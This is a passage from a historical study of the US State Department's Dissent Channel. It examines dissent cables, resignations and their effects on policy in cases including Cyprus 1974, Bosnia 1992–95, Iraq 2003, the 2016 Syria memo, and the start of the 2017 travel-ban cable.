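The four had supported waiting for the Supreme Court, so it was hard to dismiss them as opponents of the whole policy. They answered the bureau's reasons for caution one at a time, arguing that the United States had no vital interests in Chile and that Chile depended on American goodwill because it feared a war with Argentina. They wanted Washington to blame President Pinochet publicly, withdraw the ambassador indefinitely, end aid and cut the embassy's staff. They also proposed offering better relations if a more responsible leadership took over and brought Contreras to trial. Kreisberg (1979), in *Your Dissent Channel Memorandum of October 1, 1979*, acknowledged their paper the same day and sent copies to the Secretary and the ambassador in Santiago, among others. At the end of November the Carter administration cut the embassy's staff and ended some military sales and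 export finance. The four had asked for some of these measures, but it is unclear how much their memo contributed.

Even a dissent about paperwork could produce a partial concession. In the State Department's *Decontrol and Release of LOU and Unclassified Material* (1977), an employee taking a law course described asking who could approve sharing an unclassified cable with the class and finding that nobody knew. The employee also complained that offices were misusing the label "Limited Official Use" to hide embarrassing material. Six months later, Paul Kreisberg of Policy Planning admitted that most documents with the label had no specific legal basis for it, and passed the complaint to the official in charge of revising the rules.

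Berndt and Holzer also suggest testing whether the dissenters turned out to be right. They call several early cables prescient, including one from June 1978 in which a political counselor argued that Mobutu's government in Zaire could not reform itself. The counselor wanted the United States to work with Belgium and France to remove Mobutu or, failing that, to sharply reduce its presence there. The counselor described Mobutu's corruption accurately but predicted that somebody would overthrow him "sooner or later", and Mobutu lasted until 1997. A Secretary who ignored the cable would have seen little reason to regret it for many years.

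### Thomas Boyatt and Cyprus

In July 1974 Greek officers, acting for the military government in Athens, overthrew the president of Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island five days later. Thomas Boyatt, the director of the department's Office of Cypriot Affairs, wrote a dissent memo about how Washington had handled the crisis. His main complaint was that the United States had done too little to discourage the coup, which he had warned was coming. Bird describes the memo as nearly the opposite, a protest against Kissinger's "interventionist" policy, and says the CIA sponsored the coup, which nobody has established.

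Within days of filing the memo, Boyatt lost his job as director. Five months later, he received only an acknowledgement that the memo had arrived. His career recovered after Kissinger left office, and he became an ambassador.

Meanwhile, in the autumn of 1975, a House committee under Otis Pike subpoenaed the memo while investigating the performance of the intelligence agencies, including their work on Cyprus. Kissinger refused to hand it over. He argued that officers would stop giving candid advice if Congress could later question them about it, and he recalled the 1950s, when Senator Joseph McCarthy and others had ruined diplomats' careers over their reporting from China. Under a compromise reached in November, the department gave the committee a paper that mixed all of Boyatt's argument with material from other sources, so that nobody could tell which passages were his.

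The compromise can't have done much to protect Boyatt, since his name was already on the memo and the department had already removed him. Kissinger instead protected the department's control of its files. The compromise also set a useful precedent for later Secretaries, because it let Congress learn the substance of a dissent without receiving the original.

### Arthur Purcell in Australia

Purcell's case began with a disagreement about facts. In November 1975 Australia's governor-general dismissed the Labor government, some of whose members had hinted that they might close an American listening post at Pine Gap. The following July the ambassador, James Hargrove, asked Purcell to brief senior embassy staff on the trade unions. Purcell told them that the new conservative government was handling the unions badly and that Communists did not control the labour movement. By his account, they received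 this "frostily".

In January 1977 Purcell submitted his annual labour report. Hargrove held it for more than a month, then forwarded it with a note calling it "tendentious and, in some instances, factually erroneous". The embassy also wrote a rival report, which was very unusual. When the embassy refused to forward more of his work, Purcell began to send it through the Dissent Channel. Hargrove told Washington that this was improper and that Purcell was reluctant to pursue the mission's political objectives.

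That spring Purcell received the worst evaluation of his career and sent another dissent cable in protest. Philip Alston, who replaced Hargrove, met Purcell once and then asked the department to transfer him, adding that he hoped Purcell might not insist on "exhausting his rights". According to Purcell, Alston also told him that he had little chance of winning a fight with an ambassador and his deputy. Purcell took early retirement at the end of the year but kept his complaint going.

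The Foreign Service Grievance Board ruled on Purcell's grievance on 13 November 1978. The board commented on his "somewhat 'angular' personality" but upheld his complaint on every count. It found that he had used the channel properly and that his superiors had penalised him for it. An expert witness reviewed the three examples of poor judgement in Purcell's evaluation and concluded that Purcell had been right each time. The board ordered the department to remove the poor ratings from his file and deplored Alston's attempt to stop the grievance.

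The board refused only Purcell's request for letters of reprimand in the files of those who had broken the rules. It explained that neither ambassador was a career officer, so neither had a file. As Bird reports it, this explanation does not cover any career staff who had helped them. By then Purcell had been out of the service for almost a year, so a clean file was of little use to him.

### Tex Harris in Argentina

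Allen "Tex" Harris went to Buenos Aires in 1977 to report on human rights. Argentina's military government was abducting and killing thousands of suspected opponents, and Harris invited their relatives to the embassy and recorded their accounts. His work fit official policy, since President Carter had made human rights a priority and Congress enacted a halt to arms sales to Argentina in August 1977, to take effect in October 1978. But Carter's officials disagreed about tactics, according to the introduction to *Department of State Release of Documents on Argentina*.

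Harris's reports gave the advocates of more pressure plenty of evidence. They also antagonised his ambassador, Raúl Castro, and Bird writes that Harris eventually had to resort to the Dissent Channel. Like Purcell, he then received very poor evaluations. In 1984 AFSA gave him an award for "bureaucratic courage", but the department had not promoted him since his time in Argentina. He stayed, his career later improved, and in the 1990s he became AFSA's president.

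Harris and Purcell each used the channel to get facts past an ambassador who did not want to send them. Their reports reached Washington, so the channel worked for this purpose. Neither man needed the Secretary to change a policy. But both still had to work for the ambassadors they had bypassed, whose embassies wrote their evaluations.

### Why officers stopped using the channel

Bird cited such cases as one reason for the decline in dissent cables under Reagan, and Reinertson, the Open Forum's chair, agreed. In the Forum's classified journal, Reinertson called the channel a measure of "individual political integrity" by which the Foreign Service was "failing badly". Michael Armacost, the Under Secretary for Political Affairs, told Bird he didn't know whether the decline reflected orthodoxy or fear.

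Atherton, the director general, thought counting cables was the wrong way to measure debate. He argued that officials in Washington wrote most of the papers that set out policy options and took many views into account. This was a reasonable point about Washington, but it offered little to an officer at a distant embassy. One experienced desk officer admitted to Bird that when things were busy, "these cables from the embassies just are not read".

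Officers abroad did have other ways to get a view across. One told Bird that after a superior blocked a cable, the officer sent it to the ambassador as a memo, expecting him to like it and send it under his own name, which he did. As an ambassador, Boyatt let his staff send cables he disagreed with and added a paragraph giving his own opinion. Phil Kaplan of Policy Planning disapproved of this because he believed an embassy should give Washington a single assessment. So Atherton's explanation was probably true of embassies run by people like Boyatt and much less true of those run by people who thought like Kaplan.

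The Foreign Service Journal's later figures complicate Reinertson's explanation too. The Journal counted 75 messages in Carter's four years and 84 in the twelve years of Reagan and the elder Bush. Even without Purcell's dozen, the annual rate fell by more than half. It stayed low under Bill Clinton, with no more than nine messages a year between 1994 and 2000, and fear of Reagan's appointees cannot explain that. Carter's years may have been the exception, since Lake's office made a point of thanking people for their dissents and several of his colleagues had opposed the war in Vietnam.

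### The Sages' Group and its proposals

In 1984 an informal Open Forum working group called the Sages' Group drafted 17 proposals to make the Forum's chair more powerful and independent. Bird reports that the group wanted to move the Forum out of Policy Planning and into the Secretary's own office, with a separate budget, a full-time chair and vice chair, and support staff. The chair would have the right to attend the Secretary's staff meetings and any other meeting in the department.

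The Sages complained that many officers saw the channel as "merely a management tool" for relieving pressure. They claimed that neither the Secretary nor the Under Secretary ever saw dissent messages. This was an exaggeration, since the Geneva cable had reached the Under Secretary twice. The Sages wanted both officials to promise to read the messages and personally direct the replies. They also proposed printing the messages in the Forum's classified journal so that more people would see them.

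The Forum's members discussed the proposals on 26 June 1984. Reinertson criticised how the department handled dissents, and Peter Rodman, the new head of Policy Planning, replied that the channel was working splendidly. Secretary George Shultz arrived late and spoke briefly about the need to prevent leaks.

It is unclear whether Shultz ever formally rejected the proposals, but the most important ones failed. Policy Planning kept the channel, and the 1998 rules on who may read a message prevent it from being printed in a journal. Reinertson would have welcomed the chair's power to clear replies, though there is no sign that the Sages were responsible for it. Berndt and Holzer quote Secretary Antony Blinken telling an audience at the department's training institute in October 2021 that he was reading and responding to every dissent. The Sages had wanted something close to this from Shultz,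 but Blinken did it by choice, and his successors are free to stop.

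## Bosnia, 1992–1995, and Iraq, 2003: dissent and resignation compared

Bosnia is the case people most often cite to show that a dissent message can change policy. After the country declared independence from Yugoslavia in 1992, Bosnian Serb forces backed by Slobodan Milosevic's government in Serbia besieged Sarajevo and killed or drove out Muslims in the territory they took. The war ended with the Dayton Accords, which American diplomats negotiated in November 1995. The Congressional Research Service found that dissent messages rarely seem to affect policy, but it cited as an exception a leaked 1992 message that "has been credited as an impetus" to Dayton. It did not say who wrote the message or who credited it.

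The Research Service's description fits no known message and probably combines two. Three diplomats sent a dissent cable about Bosnia in December 1992, but there is no sign that anyone leaked it. A letter to Secretary of State Warren Christopher in April 1993 did leak, but it had not gone through the Dissent Channel.

### What the diplomats sent

The first protest was the resignation of George Kenney, the deputy on the Yugoslavia desk, on 25 August 1992. In an oral history, Kenney (1998) described drafting a paragraph about concentration camps for President George H. W. Bush's evening reading. His draft attributed most of the abuses to Serbs. The office of Lawrence Eagleburger, by then the department's second-ranking official, changed the text to say that all factions ran camps and committed abuses.

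Kenney never wrote a dissent memo. He dealt every day with a colleague whose spouse, the Executive Secretary, received such memos, so he assumed the leadership already knew what he thought. He later wished he had left a written record. In Government Executive's *The Unquiet Americans* (2003), he said his colleagues weren't afraid of the channel but "just thought it was a waste of time".

The cable of December 1992 came from three officers who had shared responsibility for Yugoslav affairs. Johnson (1994) reports in *The Pin-Stripe Approach to Genocide* that they wanted the department to declare that Milosevic was engaged in genocide. Johnson was a State Department officer himself, and Congressman Frank McCloskey put his essay into the Congressional Record. That same December, Eagleburger publicly named Serb leaders responsible for war crimes, and the United States voted for a UN resolution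 that called ethnic cleansing a form of genocide. The cable may have encouraged these steps, though it is unclear which came first. Johnson found that nobody then told the department or the CIA to build cases against the leaders Eagleburger had named.

Bill Clinton took office in January 1993 after promising a tougher policy, and the department's Balkan specialists were dismayed when he did not adopt one. Bogue, then the Yugoslavia desk officer, recalled that officials between her office and the Secretary rewrote memos to play down the atrocities (Bogue 2025). Marshall Harris, the Bosnia desk officer, proposed a letter to Christopher. "We did not use the dissent channel," Bogue said. She thought of it as something for embassies, and the group wanted to be sure nobody would water the letter down. The channel would also have protected their wording, so it must have had little standing with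 them.

They finished the letter late on a Friday. A friend of Bogue's on the Secretary's staff ran down to the garage and handed it to Christopher through his car window. Christopher met the group the following Monday, 19 April. The diplomats argued that sanctions and negotiation had failed and asked for military action against the Serb forces. They wrote that the result so far was "Western capitulation to Serbian aggression", in a passage printed in the Roanoke Times' *U.S. Balkan Experts Urge Use of Force in Bosnia* (1993). Christopher asked how the United States would get out once it was in. Bogue found him courteous but skeptical, and the group agreed afterwards that nothing would change.

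Bogue and Johnson both count 12 signers. Eric Rubin, a signer himself, gives 13 in The Foreign Service Journal (2013), and AFSA's award for the letter also went to 13 people. The letter was in the New York Times within a week of delivery. Rubin says it leaked after Christopher shared it with other agencies. About a year later, some of the signers each wrote down whom they suspected of leaking it, and each named a different person.

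### Protected careers and lost access

Christopher ruled out reprisals, and his spokesman confirmed this publicly. Christopher then took Bogue onto his own staff as a speechwriter, partly to show that he was open to dissent. Rubin believes he lost one assignment because of the award, but he calls the effect of the dissent itself on his career "entirely positive".

Their immediate superiors were less forgiving. Bogue's superiors were angry and embarrassed, and the signers in her office soon moved to other jobs. Stephen Walker, the Croatia desk officer, said that policymakers excluded the Balkan specialists because they suspected them of leaking. The Secretary could protect the dissenters' careers, but he did not preserve their influence over Bosnia policy, which was their main reason to stay.

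Three officials resigned that August: Harris on the 4th, Jon Western, an intelligence analyst, on the 5th, and Stephen Walker on the 23rd. In *Interview with Marshall Freeman Harris* (1998), Harris said that nobody had pressed him to change his views and that he had adequate access to senior officials. He thought he could still do some good by staying, because the policy papers he drafted would have been weaker if someone else had written them. But Clinton's officials were now using the threat of air strikes on the Serbs partly to push Bosnia's government into accepting partition, and Harris refused to help them do it.

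Stephen Walker stayed longer. In *When Is It Ethical to Resign in Protest?*, Steve Walker, an unrelated diplomat with the same name, describes how a superior told him on 20 August that the United States would privately press the Bosnians to sign a partition plan and then help to enforce it. He saw no point in writing a dissent, since 12 people had already dissented "to no avail". He had been willing to defend staying out, but he believed that the United States was now intervening on the side of the perpetrators.

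### Did the dissenters bring about Dayton?

More than two years passed between the letter and the agreement.

| Date | Dissents and resignations | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| August 1992 | Kenney resigns | Journalists expose Serb-run camps |
| December 1992 | Three officers send a dissent cable | The US votes for the UN resolution on ethnic cleansing |
| April 1993 | Balkan specialists write to Christopher | Clinton's advisers review Bosnia policy |
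| May to July 1993 | | Clinton agrees in principle to air strikes, then backs away |
| August 1993 | Harris, Western and Stephen Walker resign | NATO threatens air strikes over Sarajevo |
| February to April 1994 | | A shell kills dozens in a Sarajevo market; NATO aircraft attack Serb positions near Goražde |
| July 1995 | | Srebrenica falls; the Senate votes to lift the arms embargo on Bosnia |
| August 1995 | | The House does the same; Croatia defeats the Serbs in the Krajina region; another shell hits the Sarajevo market; NATO starts a bombing campaign |
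| November 1995 | | The parties agree to the Dayton Accords |

If the letter had any effect, it was most likely in the spring of 1993. On 1 May, less than two weeks after the meeting, Christopher explained Clinton's agreement in principle to air strikes, according to a list of official statements in Time. But the Los Angeles Times' *State Dept. Aides Urge Use of Military Force in Bosnia* shows that the policy review had begun the week before the meeting, so the letter probably didn't prompt it. Madeleine Albright, the ambassador to the UN, had also urged air strikes, and she had far more influence than a group of desk officers. The change did not last, and by 3 June Christopher was saying that Bosnia did not involve America's vital interests.

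By August the administration was threatening air strikes again. Pringle (1993), in *US voices raised for taking decisive action*, wrote that critics, including those who signed the April letter, had "stung" the administration into acting. This may be partly true, but Pringle also mentions the fear of watching Sarajevo fall on television.

The causes of the change in 1995 are much easier to see. Bosnian Serb troops took Srebrenica, a town under UN protection, on 11 July and killed more than 8,300 men and boys (Burton, 2025, *Srebrenica Doomed*). Fifteen days later the Senate voted 69 to 29 to lift the arms embargo, which mainly hurt Bosnia's government, and the House followed by 298 to 128. Clinton vetoed the bill, but both majorities were large enough to override him. If the embargo had ended, the UN peacekeepers would probably have left, and Clinton would have had to send the American troops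 he had promised to help them withdraw.

The Croatian army drove Serb forces out of the Krajina, inside Croatia, in early August 1995, then joined Bosnian government troops in western Bosnia. Their advance reduced Serb-held territory from about 70 percent of Bosnia in 1994 to roughly half by the autumn of 1995. NATO's bombing, which began on 30 August, added to the pressure on the Serbs. The Dayton Accords gave them 49 percent of the country.

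The signers claim little credit for the later shift in policy. Rubin says the letter did not change policy directly but "helped create the climate" for the shift. Bogue has "always been reluctant to claim that the dissent changed policy", although she notes that within a year the administration had done most of what the group suggested. She learned after the leak that Warren Zimmermann, a former ambassador to Belgrade, had privately made a similar protest to the Secretary months earlier.

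The resignations may have had more effect than the letter, because they brought expertise to Congress. Harris went to work for McCloskey, who had been pressing Christopher since April to say whether the Serb campaign was genocide. Johnson shows that several of the department's bureaus spent months redrafting an answer to McCloskey's questions. In the summer of 1993, Harris estimated that about 100 representatives and 25 to 30 senators wanted a more active policy. The majorities in 1995 were far larger, but much of the killing, including the massacre at Srebrenica, had happened in between.

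The Dayton Accords were not what the dissenters had wanted. They kept Bosnia as one state but divided it into two parts, one of them Serb. Harris and Stephen Walker had resigned to avoid helping with a similar division. The 1993 letter therefore deserves some credit for keeping military action under discussion, but very little for Dayton. The 1992 cable, the only one of the two sent through the Dissent Channel, deserves even less.

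### Who used the channel over Iraq

Three diplomats resigned publicly before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. John Brady Kiesling, the political counselor in Athens, sent his resignation letter to Secretary of State Colin Powell on 27 February. John H. Brown, who was teaching at Georgetown University, resigned on 10 March. Ann Wright, the second-ranking officer at the embassy in Mongolia, sent her letter on 19 March, hours before the first strikes on Baghdad.

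The Congressional Research Service lists Wright, Kiesling, Brown and a fourth officer, Keith Mines, as users of the Dissent Channel. Wright and Mines have confirmed that they used it. There is no first-hand evidence that Kiesling or Brown did, and Kiesling's resignation letter does not mention a dissent cable. A critic writing in The Foreign Service Journal in June 2003 saw no indication that Wright, Kiesling or Brown had used the channel. The critic was wrong about Wright but may have been right about the other two.

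Wright sent her dissent cable in early March, a couple of weeks before the war. The department's reply reached her only after she had resigned. In an interview published by ADST, an oral history association for diplomats, she described it as little more than "about three days' worth of press guidance". Powell's note about her resignation was warmer. Officers who had helped draft it told her he had rewritten a perfunctory version himself.

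Richard Haass, the director of Policy Planning, signed the reply to Wright's cable. In an article six years later, which Wright quotes in The Foreign Service Journal (2013), he wrote that he too had "leaned against proceeding" with the war. Wright had doubted the evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Haass had assumed that the weapons existed, and wrote that he would have been firmly opposed to the war if he had known they did not. Even so, both had misgivings about the invasion, and the reply she received contained only the administration's case for it.

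Mines dissented and stayed. He sent his first cable from Budapest and later admitted, in The Foreign Service Journal (2013), that a mid-level diplomat there was not going to change the course of the war. He then served in Iraq and wrote a second dissent after returning, which he thinks got more attention because officials had become more open to new approaches. Mines argued for giving the UN the lead in Iraq if it would be more effective than the Americans. AFSA gave him an award in 2004. The blog post *dissent award* (2004) quotes the citation, via the Washington Post, as saying that "some" of his ideas "have, belatedly, been adopted".

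The administration was already occupying Iraq and could act on Mines's advice about how to run the country, whereas Wright was asking it to call off an invasion. Still, Mines came to believe that publishing an argument would usually do more than sending it to Policy Planning. He said the Post's report on his award drew far more attention to the issue than his cable had.

The resignations did not stop the war. Kiesling said that the department's reply thanked him for his service and repeated its talking points. *The Duty of Diplomatic Dissent*, written after the war had gone badly, concludes that dissent channels and public resignations have had little effect on policy unless dissenters also mobilise domestic politics. That conclusion helps explain the difference from Bosnia, where Harris could join a congressman who was already fighting the policy. Congress had authorised the use of force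 against Iraq in October 2002, five months before Wright resigned.

### Why Kiesling stayed in 1993 and left in 2003

Kiesling dissented over Bosnia and stayed. Government Executive reports that he was the Romania desk officer in 1993 and signed the letter to Christopher. The magazine says the group used the Dissent Channel, but Bogue's account is more reliable on this point.

Kiesling does not seem to have compared the two decisions directly. He came closest in *Letter of Resignation* (Kiesling, 2003), where he told Powell that "until this Administration" he had been able to believe that upholding the President's policies also served the American people and the world. "I believe it no longer," he wrote. After 20 years he had come to expect cynical or selfish decisions and could live with them, but he now thought the government was dismantling the alliances and institutions that made his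 work worthwhile. Clinton's failure to act in Bosnia had evidently not destroyed Kiesling's faith in American policy as a whole.

Kiesling's job had also changed. In 1993 he worked on Romania in Washington and could object to the Bosnia policy without having to defend it to anyone. In Athens he had to defend the coming war to Greeks and other Europeans. The Nation's *Brady Kiesling's Tale* describes a dinner in January 2003 at which he argued for the invasion and realised afterwards "how threadbare and unconvincing" he had been. He ended his resignation letter with a similar reason, that he could not reconcile his conscience with representing the administration.

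Kiesling also had personal reasons for resigning. He had left classified papers unsecured often enough to lose his eligibility for promotion for a year, and his ambassador had refused to support him. He said that anger at the ambassador, together with his unease about the war, gave him the courage to resign. This doesn't make his objection to the war less sincere, but it makes his resignation a poor test of whether Iraq was a stronger reason to leave than Bosnia. He gave up a good deal by leaving at 45, with no other job and no pension until he was 62.

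## The Syria memo of 2016

Like the Bosnia letter of 1993, the Syria memo of June 2016 asked a cautious president to use military force. Fifty-one State Department officials signed it and sent it through the Dissent Channel, and two newspapers reported its contents the same day.

By 2016, the Syrian civil war had lasted five years and killed between 250,000 and 500,000 people. President Obama had called on Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to step aside, but was using American force in Syria only against the Islamic State, an extremist group that held part of the country. He opposed Assad through aid to some rebels and negotiations led by Secretary of State John Kerry. In 2013 Obama had threatened to strike Assad's forces if they used chemical weapons, but he called off the strikes after they used them. Russia's air force joined the war on Assad's side in September 2015. In February 2016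 the United States and Russia negotiated a partial ceasefire, which Assad's forces kept violating. According to *Syria memo shakes up Washington but unlikely to shift policy*, an Associated Press analysis on iNFOnews, the administration wanted to preserve Syria's state and army for a future transitional government and hoped that Russia and Iran would help.

### What the signers proposed

The draft of the *State Dept Dissent Memo* (2016) that became public argued that the ceasefire was failing because Assad had little to fear from breaking it. As long as he had the military advantage, he would resist the compromises that nearly all the opposition groups and governments in the region wanted.

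The signers proposed "targeted military strikes" in response to the government's worst violations. The United States would use aircraft and missiles fired from a distance, but no ground troops. The strikes were meant to make Assad observe the ceasefire and negotiate over a transitional government. The signers also wanted a more disciplined diplomatic effort, organised like the nuclear talks with Iran and fully backed by the White House.

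The memo made its moral case briefly and argued mostly from strategy. The signers wrote that the United States could not defeat the Islamic State without Syria's Sunni Arabs, whom Assad was bombing and starving and who regarded him as their main enemy. They argued that Kurdish fighters could not be expected to hold territory far outside Kurdish areas, and that Assad's own army was exhausted. Less bombing would also mean fewer refugees, at a time when their arrival was straining European politics. Their main argument was that a credible threat of force would give American diplomats more leverage.

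The signers were vague about how much force they wanted. In one passage they described the strikes as a response to particular violations, but in another they looked forward to the calm that would follow "after the regime's warplanes are grounded". Grounding an air force would take a much larger campaign than occasional missile strikes.

They made no real legal argument either. The closest they came was quoting a declaration of 17 May by the countries overseeing the ceasefire, under which a persistent violator could lose the ceasefire's protection. Losing that protection would not in itself have given the United States a right to attack. Marjorie Cohn, a legal scholar, pointed out that the UN resolution mentioned in the memo did not authorise force.

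According to *51 U.S. Diplomats Urge Strikes against Assad in Syria* (Landler, 2016), nearly all the signers were mid-level officials who had worked on Syria during the previous five years. They included a Syria desk officer and a former deputy to the ambassador in Damascus, but nobody senior. Robert Ford, a former ambassador to Syria, said in *Internal US Memo Critical of Syria Policy Draws 50-plus Signatures* (Dockins and Fatzick, 2016) that since joining the department in 1985, he had never heard of a dissent message with even ten signatures. The signers' experience made them credible on the failure of the ceasefire, but they had less authority on whether air strikes would change Assad's mind, which was partly a military question.

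### From secret draft to meeting with Kerry

A small group wrote the first version of the memo in secret before telling their superiors, according to a Reuters report in The Himalayan Times, *Obama, despite dissent on Syria, not shifting toward strikes on Assad* (2016). Someone familiar with the matter told Reuters that the group wanted to "spark internal discourse" and had not meant the memo to become public. Ziadeh (2016) writes in *The State Department's "Dissent Memo" and US Options in Syria* that the memo was submitted to the Policy Planning Staff on 16 June. A State Department official had given a draft to The New York Times, which published its story that day. The draft was marked "sensitive but unclassified", but the department classified the final version, so leaking the draft may have carried less legal risk.

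Kerry was in Copenhagen on 17 June and had not yet seen the memo when reporters asked him about it. He praised the Dissent Channel and promised to meet the signers. His spokesman, John Kirby, said there would be no reprisals. Kirby also ruled out an investigation of the leak, according to *State Dept* (2016) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. This was a notable concession, given the department's rules against disclosure. By 20 June Kerry had read the memo, and he told reporters it "was very good" (The Washington Times, 2016).

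Vice President Joe Biden was much less welcoming, saying on television the next morning that the administration had examined all these ideas long ago and that the signers had not explained how to carry out any of them. A few hours later Kerry spent half an hour with some of the signers, eight according to David Sanger of The New York Times and about ten according to Kirby. Kerry asked them what the legal basis for bombing Assad's forces would be, what would happen if American and Russian aircraft clashed by accident or an American pilot was shot down, and how the campaign would affect the fight against the Islamic State. He was careful not to agree with them openly.

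Sanger found it remarkable that even some of the people who ran Syria diplomacy day to day had never heard the reasons for the administration's caution. The meeting was at least useful for explaining those reasons to them. Their earlier ignorance also weakens Biden's complaint a little, since the signers could not easily answer objections that nobody had explained to them.

The White House responded publicly on 22 June. In *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest* (2016), Earnest said that Obama approved of the channel and would welcome new ideas, but that the administration had already considered the memo's proposals. He admitted that he had not read the memo. He also said that Obama's military advisers had not put forward a plan that would overcome the objections to attacking Assad.

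Kirby said on 21 June that the Policy Planning Staff had nearly finished its formal reply to the signers, according to Sputnik (2016). He had already said that the department would not publish it. No text seems to have come out since, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reply addressed the signers' arguments or repeated the administration's.

There is no public evidence that anyone punished the signers. Current and former officials told Reuters that the signers might have put their careers at risk, but Kerry's public welcome would have made open retaliation embarrassing. The newspapers also withheld the signers' names, which protected them but means that a poor evaluation or a lost assignment could easily have gone unnoticed. Reuters's source said that none of the signers planned to resign. Ford had left the Foreign Service in 2014 out of frustration with the same policy, and his departure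 had not changed it either.

### Would strikes have worked?

Jeremy Shapiro, who had worked at the State Department until 2013, agreed with Biden that the memo contained nothing new. In *Speaking Nonsense to Power* (Shapiro, 2016), he recalled wasting months on "half-baked ideas for cleverly calibrated uses of force" and wrote that Obama had rejected such ideas because they made little sense. The comparison was not entirely fair to the signers, who wanted to enforce a ceasefire that had not existed when Shapiro was at the department. But the Russian air force had also arrived in Syria since he left, and its presence made every option more dangerous.

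Shapiro's more serious argument was that Assad's allies also believed in negotiating from strength. Russia and Iran had responded to each increase in support for the rebels from the United States and its partners by giving Assad more help. Russia had intervened in 2015 because it feared that Assad's government was close to collapse. Stephen Biddle, a professor who had advised American commanders, expected Russia to respond to air strikes by attacking the rebels harder.

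Andrew Tabler, a Syria specialist at a Washington think tank, defended the memo. "The threat of strikes brings dramatic results," he told the Associated Press, and the point was to punish ceasefire violations, not to invade. Assad had agreed to give up his chemical weapons in 2013 while Obama was threatening to attack, but he could do that and stay in power. The United States now wanted him to negotiate his own departure, and it was not clear that a few missiles would persuade him.

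The signers knew that strikes might damage relations with Russia and that Assad "might prove resilient". They wrote that they were not advocating a slippery slope towards war with Russia. Earnest asked what the United States would do if it fired one round of missiles and Assad still refused to negotiate. It could fire more, gradually expand the war, or give up. The memo's greatest weakness was that it contained no answer to this question, since Assad could simply wait if he thought the Americans would stop after one round.

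Landler noted that the draft also did not discuss what would happen if Assad lost power, a question that American commanders had raised. The question was pressing because the fall of dictators in Iraq and Libya had led to years of violence. In *Evading the Point*, Hof (2016) replied that the signers had not called for violent regime change and were trying to protect civilians and make diplomacy possible. This accurately described their immediate aims, but they also wanted a transitional government to replace Assad, so they needed to explain how it would keep order.

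The legal dispute was mostly between former government lawyers. In Just Security's *Would airstrikes against Assad be lawful and effective*, Ashley Deeks and Marty Lederman argued that the UN Charter forbids attacking another state without the Security Council's approval, except in self-defence, even for humanitarian reasons. They also doubted that the President could start a campaign of airstrikes without Congress. They called the memo's silence on these points "alarming" and suspected that the signers had not consulted the department's lawyers.

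Harold Koh, formerly the department's chief lawyer, answered in Just Security's *Another Legal View of the Dissent Channel Cable on Syria* that legal advice was not the diplomats' job. NATO had bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Security Council's approval, and Britain had considered that lawful. He added that in 2013 the White House's own counsel had described a possible attack on Syria as "justified and legitimate under international law". Koh was right that officials can propose a policy without writing a legal brief for it. But the legal basis was among the first things Kerry asked about, and talking to a lawyer would have better prepared the signers.

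### A Secretary who already agreed

Kerry hardly needed persuading that Assad would negotiate only under military pressure. At a White House debate in June 2013, he had held up a department report warning that Assad would take inaction as a "green light" to keep using chemical weapons. He had pressed for stronger action since then, and Obama had refused. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said the signers were asking for the policy Kerry himself had routinely recommended. RFE/RL's *Kerry 'Frustrated' Syrian Diplomacy Not Backed With U.S. Force Threat* (2016) describes a September 2016 recording in which he told a group of Syrians that three or four people in the administration had argued for force, "and I lost the argument".

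An opinion article in Common Dreams (2016) called the use of the channel a device to make the memo look independent of senior officials. The writer pointed out that the rules reserve the channel for people who cannot get a hearing in the usual way, and that the signers all worked on Syria and had probably been free to say what they thought for years. The point about the rules has some force, but there is no evidence that Kerry or his aides arranged the memo. The drafters apparently hid the first version from their superiors, and the publicity put Kerry in an awkward position because he did not want to seem at odds with the President.

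The memo did help one side of an argument that senior officials were already having. Dissent Channel messages go to the Secretary of State, and Kerry, unlike Obama, sided with the signers. A senior official told Reuters that Kerry would have to decide whether to bring the memo to Obama's attention, but the leak made that decision unnecessary. Sanger thought the memo had leaked so quickly that someone clearly meant to send Obama a message.

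If so, it failed. Within a month, at the White House briefing of 14 July, reporters were asking about an American offer to cooperate militarily with Russia, Assad's ally, against the Islamic State and al-Qaeda. The ceasefire collapsed for good in September, and Kerry was still complaining that he had no serious threat of force behind him. Shapiro argued that the leak had hurt the State Department, because presidents keep diplomats out of their decisions when they expect to be embarrassed by them. He gave no example of Obama doing so over the memo, but the risk he described was real.

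An official familiar with the memo suggested to The Wall Street Journal, in a remark quoted by Common Dreams, that the leaker may have had the next president in mind. Hillary Clinton, the likely Democratic candidate, wanted a no-fly zone over rebel-held areas and would probably have been more receptive to the memo, but she lost the election in November.

### The airbase strike of April 2017

President Trump ordered a missile strike on a Syrian airbase on 6 April 2017, after a chemical attack on civilians. The strike resembled what the memo's signers had asked for, a limited attack from a distance to punish Assad's government for harming civilians. The Congressional Research Service's paper on the Dissent Channel, dated the following day, still listed the Syria memo among those that had not shifted policy. The paper was probably finished before the strike.

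They would have had little reason to change their conclusion. According to the legal blog Take Care, the administration's stated aim was to deter Syria from using chemical weapons again. The signers had wanted strikes to enforce a general ceasefire, which had since collapsed, and to support a major diplomatic campaign, which Trump did not start. Trump's attack was much closer to the one Obama had threatened and abandoned in 2013. There is no evidence that Trump or his advisers consulted the memo, and the idea of striking Assad had been familiar in Washington for years before the memo.

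The strike revived the legal argument. Opinio Juris' *Syria Dissents* (2016) had predicted that the next administration would face it early in its term. Koh suggested that the strike might be lawful as a humanitarian intervention, but Verdict's *Was Trump’s Bombing Syria Legal* (2017) reports Lederman's reply that the strike did not meet all of Koh's own criteria. The strike also left the argument over the memo's strategy unsettled. It did not lead to the war with Russia that some of the memo's critics had feared, but a single attack carried less risk than the continuing threat the signers had proposed. It did not bring Assad to a settlement either.

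## The travel-ban cable of 2017

Seven months after the Syria memo, about 1,000 State Department employees signed a dissent cable against President Trump's first travel ban. Trump issued the executive order on 27 January 2017, a week after taking office. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *State Department dissent*, it barred citizens of seven Muslim-majority countries from entering the United States for 90 days, suspended refugee admissions for 120 days and kept out Syrian refugees indefinitely. The seven countries were Iran, Iraq, Libya, Somalia, Sudan, Syria and Yemen.

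Diplomats were badly prepared to carry out the order. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the department sent embassies contradictory instructions, including on how to treat dual citizens. Staff at one embassy, who had heard that the order was coming, tipped bins of approved passports onto the floor to find those from countries they thought it would cover. They put visas in these passports until Trump signed the order.

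### How the draft collected signatures

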